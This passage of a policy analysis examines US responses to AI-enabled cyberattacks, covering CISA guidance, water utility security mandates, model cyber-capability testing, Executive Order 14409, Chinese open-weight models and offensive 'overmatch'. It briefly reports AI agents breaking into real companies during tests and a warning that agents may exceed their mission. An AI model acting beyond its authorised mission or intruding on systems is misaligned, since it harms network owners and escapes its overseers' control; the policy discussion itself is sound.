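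CISA, the US government's cyber security agency, is more cautious. Its 30 November alert, *Defending Against Malicious Use of Agentic Offensive Frameworks* (2026), advises organisations to name people who may carry out "preapproved and tested containment actions" during an incident. They don't have to wait for a manager's approval, but a person still has to act, so this helps little when nobody is on duty. None of the alert's recommended actions involves deception.

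### A binding clock for water utilities

The second recommendation has the firmest support. About two-thirds of the models reliably got into the test network without a login, so defenders should plan for intruders who get in, whether or not a single model can complete the attack. According to CISA's alert, by November the agency had responded to numerous real incidents in the US in which attackers used AI agents to automate parts of an intrusion. The victims included federal agencies, state and local governments, and operators of critical infrastructure.

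Booz Allen wants CISA and the agencies responsible for each sector to set minimum standards, deadlines for repairs and regular exercises. For a water utility, that could mean separating the office network from the computers that run the pumps, so that a stolen billing login does not give access to the pumps. Testers using current AI tools would then try to reach the pump controls from an office computer. An independent assessor would check how far they got and whether the water kept flowing. The utility would have to fix any serious weakness by a set date, and its executives would be accountable for the result.

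Respondents to the Velocity Survey chose the two biggest obstacles to stricter access controls on industrial systems. Fifty-six percent picked equipment too old to support modern security, and 37 percent picked a shortage of staff who understand both the machinery and cyber security.

Small utilities have the least money and expertise to overcome these obstacles, and they make up most of the country's 150,000 drinking water and wastewater providers. Starting in late July, a coordinated series of attacks hit at least 30 systems in 12 states. Experts told Willson that the weaknesses were well known and had simple fixes. Michael Garcia, a former CISA policy official, said specialists had known about the missing basic protections for decades.

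This suggests that much of an "AI-cyber readiness standard" would be ordinary security. CISA's alert supports this, stating that the new tools let attackers work faster and on more targets without changing their techniques or the flaws they look for. AI mainly changes how quickly the utility must contain the intruder, which is a good reason to use current AI in the exercises.

Congress has failed for most of two decades to agree on minimum cybersecurity standards for water utilities. In August, Democratic senators Adam Schiff and Amy Klobuchar introduced the Water Cyber Shield Act, which would let the Environmental Protection Agency order utilities to fix weaknesses and require large ones to undergo evaluations. The Biden administration attempted something similar three years earlier, but Republican-led states and industry groups defeated it. Shelley Moore Capito, the Republican chair of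 the responsible Senate committee, called the attacks "frightening" but said that utilities needed more resources.

The AI Cyber Defense Act, a bipartisan House bill introduced by Josh Gottheimer on 21 September, offers resources without a mandate. It would authorise $100 million from 2027 to 2031 for a CISA programme that gives infrastructure operators free access to frontier AI (Starks, 2026, *After water attacks, Capitol Hill offers its own proposal*). Small, rural and publicly owned operators would have priority. Even if water providers received all the money, it would come to only about $670 each over the five years, so the programme could help only a small share of them. Congress would also have to vote for the funds, and the Trump administration has cut CISA's budget significantly.

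CSIS's *Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders* similarly recommends giving municipal water systems and electric utilities free tools, money and technical help. Without such help, a mandate might lead to many failed exercises and few repairs.

Only the federal government faces anything close to a binding deadline. On 10 June, CISA (2026) ordered agencies to fix their most dangerous software flaws quickly and let them postpone less urgent repairs. Agencies must consider whether a flaw is exposed to the internet, whether attackers already exploit it or could automate doing so, and how much damage it would allow. For the most urgent flaws, the directive shortens the deadline to three days, according to HSToday's *CISA Issues New Directive*.

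Inside Privacy's *CISA Releases Binding Operational Directive on Prioritizing Security Updates Based on Risk* reports that CISA issued the directive partly because of AI's effect on the number of known flaws and the time available to repair them, and that it "strongly encourages" everyone else to follow it. The directive mostly measures how fast agencies make repairs. Booz Allen wants operators to show they can contain an intruder, which is harder to check but probably more useful against an attacker who has a stolen login.

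Booz Allen proposes no dates or minimum standards of its own. New federal rules for even one sector would be unlikely to take effect before the company's six-month forecast ends in March 2027.

### Testing whole systems

The third recommendation follows from the harness result for Claude Sonnet, and it would make sense even if the improvement were much smaller than Booz Allen implies. Booz Allen would have to add harnesses to its own index to meet the recommendation.

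For the water sector, government testers could run each important new model with several harnesses on a copy of a typical utility's network. If an open-weight model started getting from the office computers to the pump controls, regulators could tighten the standards before criminals were able to do the same. Vetted specialists could use restricted models to look for weaknesses in real utilities, with their work logged and monitored.

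President Trump had ordered parts of such a programme three months before Booz Allen's report. Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), requires agencies to create a classified test of models' cyber abilities. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers can voluntarily give the government access to these models for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive them.

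The order also tells CISA to help local authorities and operators such as rural hospitals, community banks and utilities access security tools, including covered models where appropriate. But it directs agencies to assess "AI models" and does not mention harnesses. It rules out using the testing provisions to create a mandatory licence for new models. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Trump EO Starts the Next Phase of AI Cybersecurity Policy* describes the order as governing AI through security, infrastructure and procurement policy instead of a separate regulatory regime.

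The White House completed the voluntary framework by its August deadline, according to *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026), but still had not published it in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. The government gave big companies a preview that largely left out open-source developers, according to *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026). Some secrecy is reasonable, since a detailed test could help attackers. But Booz Allen wants the results to feed into requirements for infrastructure, and a water utility cannot adjust its defences in response to warnings it does not receive.

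The federal evaluators at CAISI have already begun testing foreign models, assessing Kimi K3 with UK AISI in July. The model scored 32.2 percent on ExploitBench, while the top American models averaged 76.2 percent (Shen, 2026, *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*). A permanent programme would repeat such tests with better harnesses and as new models appear. A bill by Republican Jay Obernolte could make CAISI's position more secure by establishing it in law and authorising its funding. A House committee advanced the bill in June (Roll Call, 2026, *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science*).

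Pressure for stricter oversight grew after AI agents broke into real companies during tests. In October, CISA, the NSA and other agencies recommended independent testing of frontier models and stronger isolation of test environments, but the guidance is voluntary (Johnson, 2026, *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems*). The White House's new Super Intelligence Force told developers to report incidents, according to Stan (2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). Democratic Senator Maria Cantwell and Republican Senator Mike Rounds asked the administration for tougher tests, new safety standards and more use of AI in defence (Johnson, 2026, *Senators press Trump admin to rally federal government around AI safety, security*).

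*House Dems foreshadow an aggressive tone on AI, regulation* (Johnson, 2026) reports that by early December, House Democrats were planning new security rules and investigations of AI companies, while Republicans complained that the government was not enforcing existing laws.

### How far do American rules reach?

These measures do little to control a foreign model that an attacker has already downloaded. A Chinese developer has no obligation to join the voluntary framework. *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) reports that a House bill from July would let the government shut down or restrict risky models. That could work for a model on an American company's servers, but not for downloaded copies.

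In a joint report in November, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) found that businesses across the American economy also use Chinese open-weight models, and that much of this use is hard to track. The report compares the models to the cheap telecoms equipment from Huawei and ZTE that American carriers kept buying after Congress warned of the danger in 2012. It recommends building American alternatives, finding out which models organisations run, and sharing information about threats. These measures could reduce the risks of relying on Chinese software, but attackers will not tell the US government which models they use.

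Criminal law reaches somewhat further because it applies to intruders whatever model they use. Executive Order 14409 directs the attorney general to prioritise prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers. This policy may deter some criminals within reach of American courts, but probably not hackers working for a foreign state.

The most direct limits on Chinese models may come from China. In October, Moonshot said it had removed cyber-related data from the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro, the successor to Kimi K3, because it did not want its open models to advance the frontier of hacking ability. According to ChinaTechNews.com's *Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model* (2026), the Chinese government had also proposed banning exports of technology that uses AI to generate malware and restricting AI tools that find software flaws. Moonshot's precaution might not last, because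 other people can train an open-weight model further. Still, it suggests that talks with Chinese developers could achieve something American regulation cannot.

### Should the United States seek "overmatch"?

Booz Allen uses "overmatch" in two senses. In the first recommendation, it means making defenders faster and more capable than their attackers. In the findings, it also means using AI agents to speed up authorised American attacks. The company does not specify which attacks, and a government could adopt all three recommendations without expanding its offensive operations.

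Its argument for doing so is that "defense without offensive innovation cedes initiative". A country that only defends must wait for the next attack, but the ability to strike back would let it hurt its attackers, for example by disabling the servers they work from. People who build attacks also learn what defenders should look for. US models scored well above Chinese ones at finding flaws, which gives the United States a lead to use. The ambition also fits the administration's outlook. According to the Center for Cybersecurity Policy, the March 2026 National Cyber Strategy and the earlier AI Action Plan treat AI as a national security capability and a matter of geopolitical competition.

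But better attacks would not have disconnected Braham's pumps from the internet. Attack and defense can also conflict, because a government that keeps a software flaw secret for its own attacks leaves its citizens exposed to anyone else who finds it. Rival states may respond to a build-up with their own, even if the first was meant for defense, which international relations scholars call the security dilemma. Retaliation also requires knowing who attacked, and Hugging Face at first could not tell whose agents had broken into its systems. A mistaken counterattack by an autonomous agent could be hard to stop, and Booz Allen itself warns that agents may exceed their mission.

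The National Academies set a different policy goal, which is to hasten a shift to conditions in which defences can scale more effectively. They expect attackers to have the advantage in the near term. Their goal does not rule out offensive operations, but success depends on how well defenders can protect their systems.

Booz Allen's tests cannot settle the disagreement because they measured what models could do to a network, with no adversary who might be deterred or provoked. Evidence for offensive overmatch would have to come from the effects of real operations, such as whether a hacking group stayed offline after the United States disrupted it.
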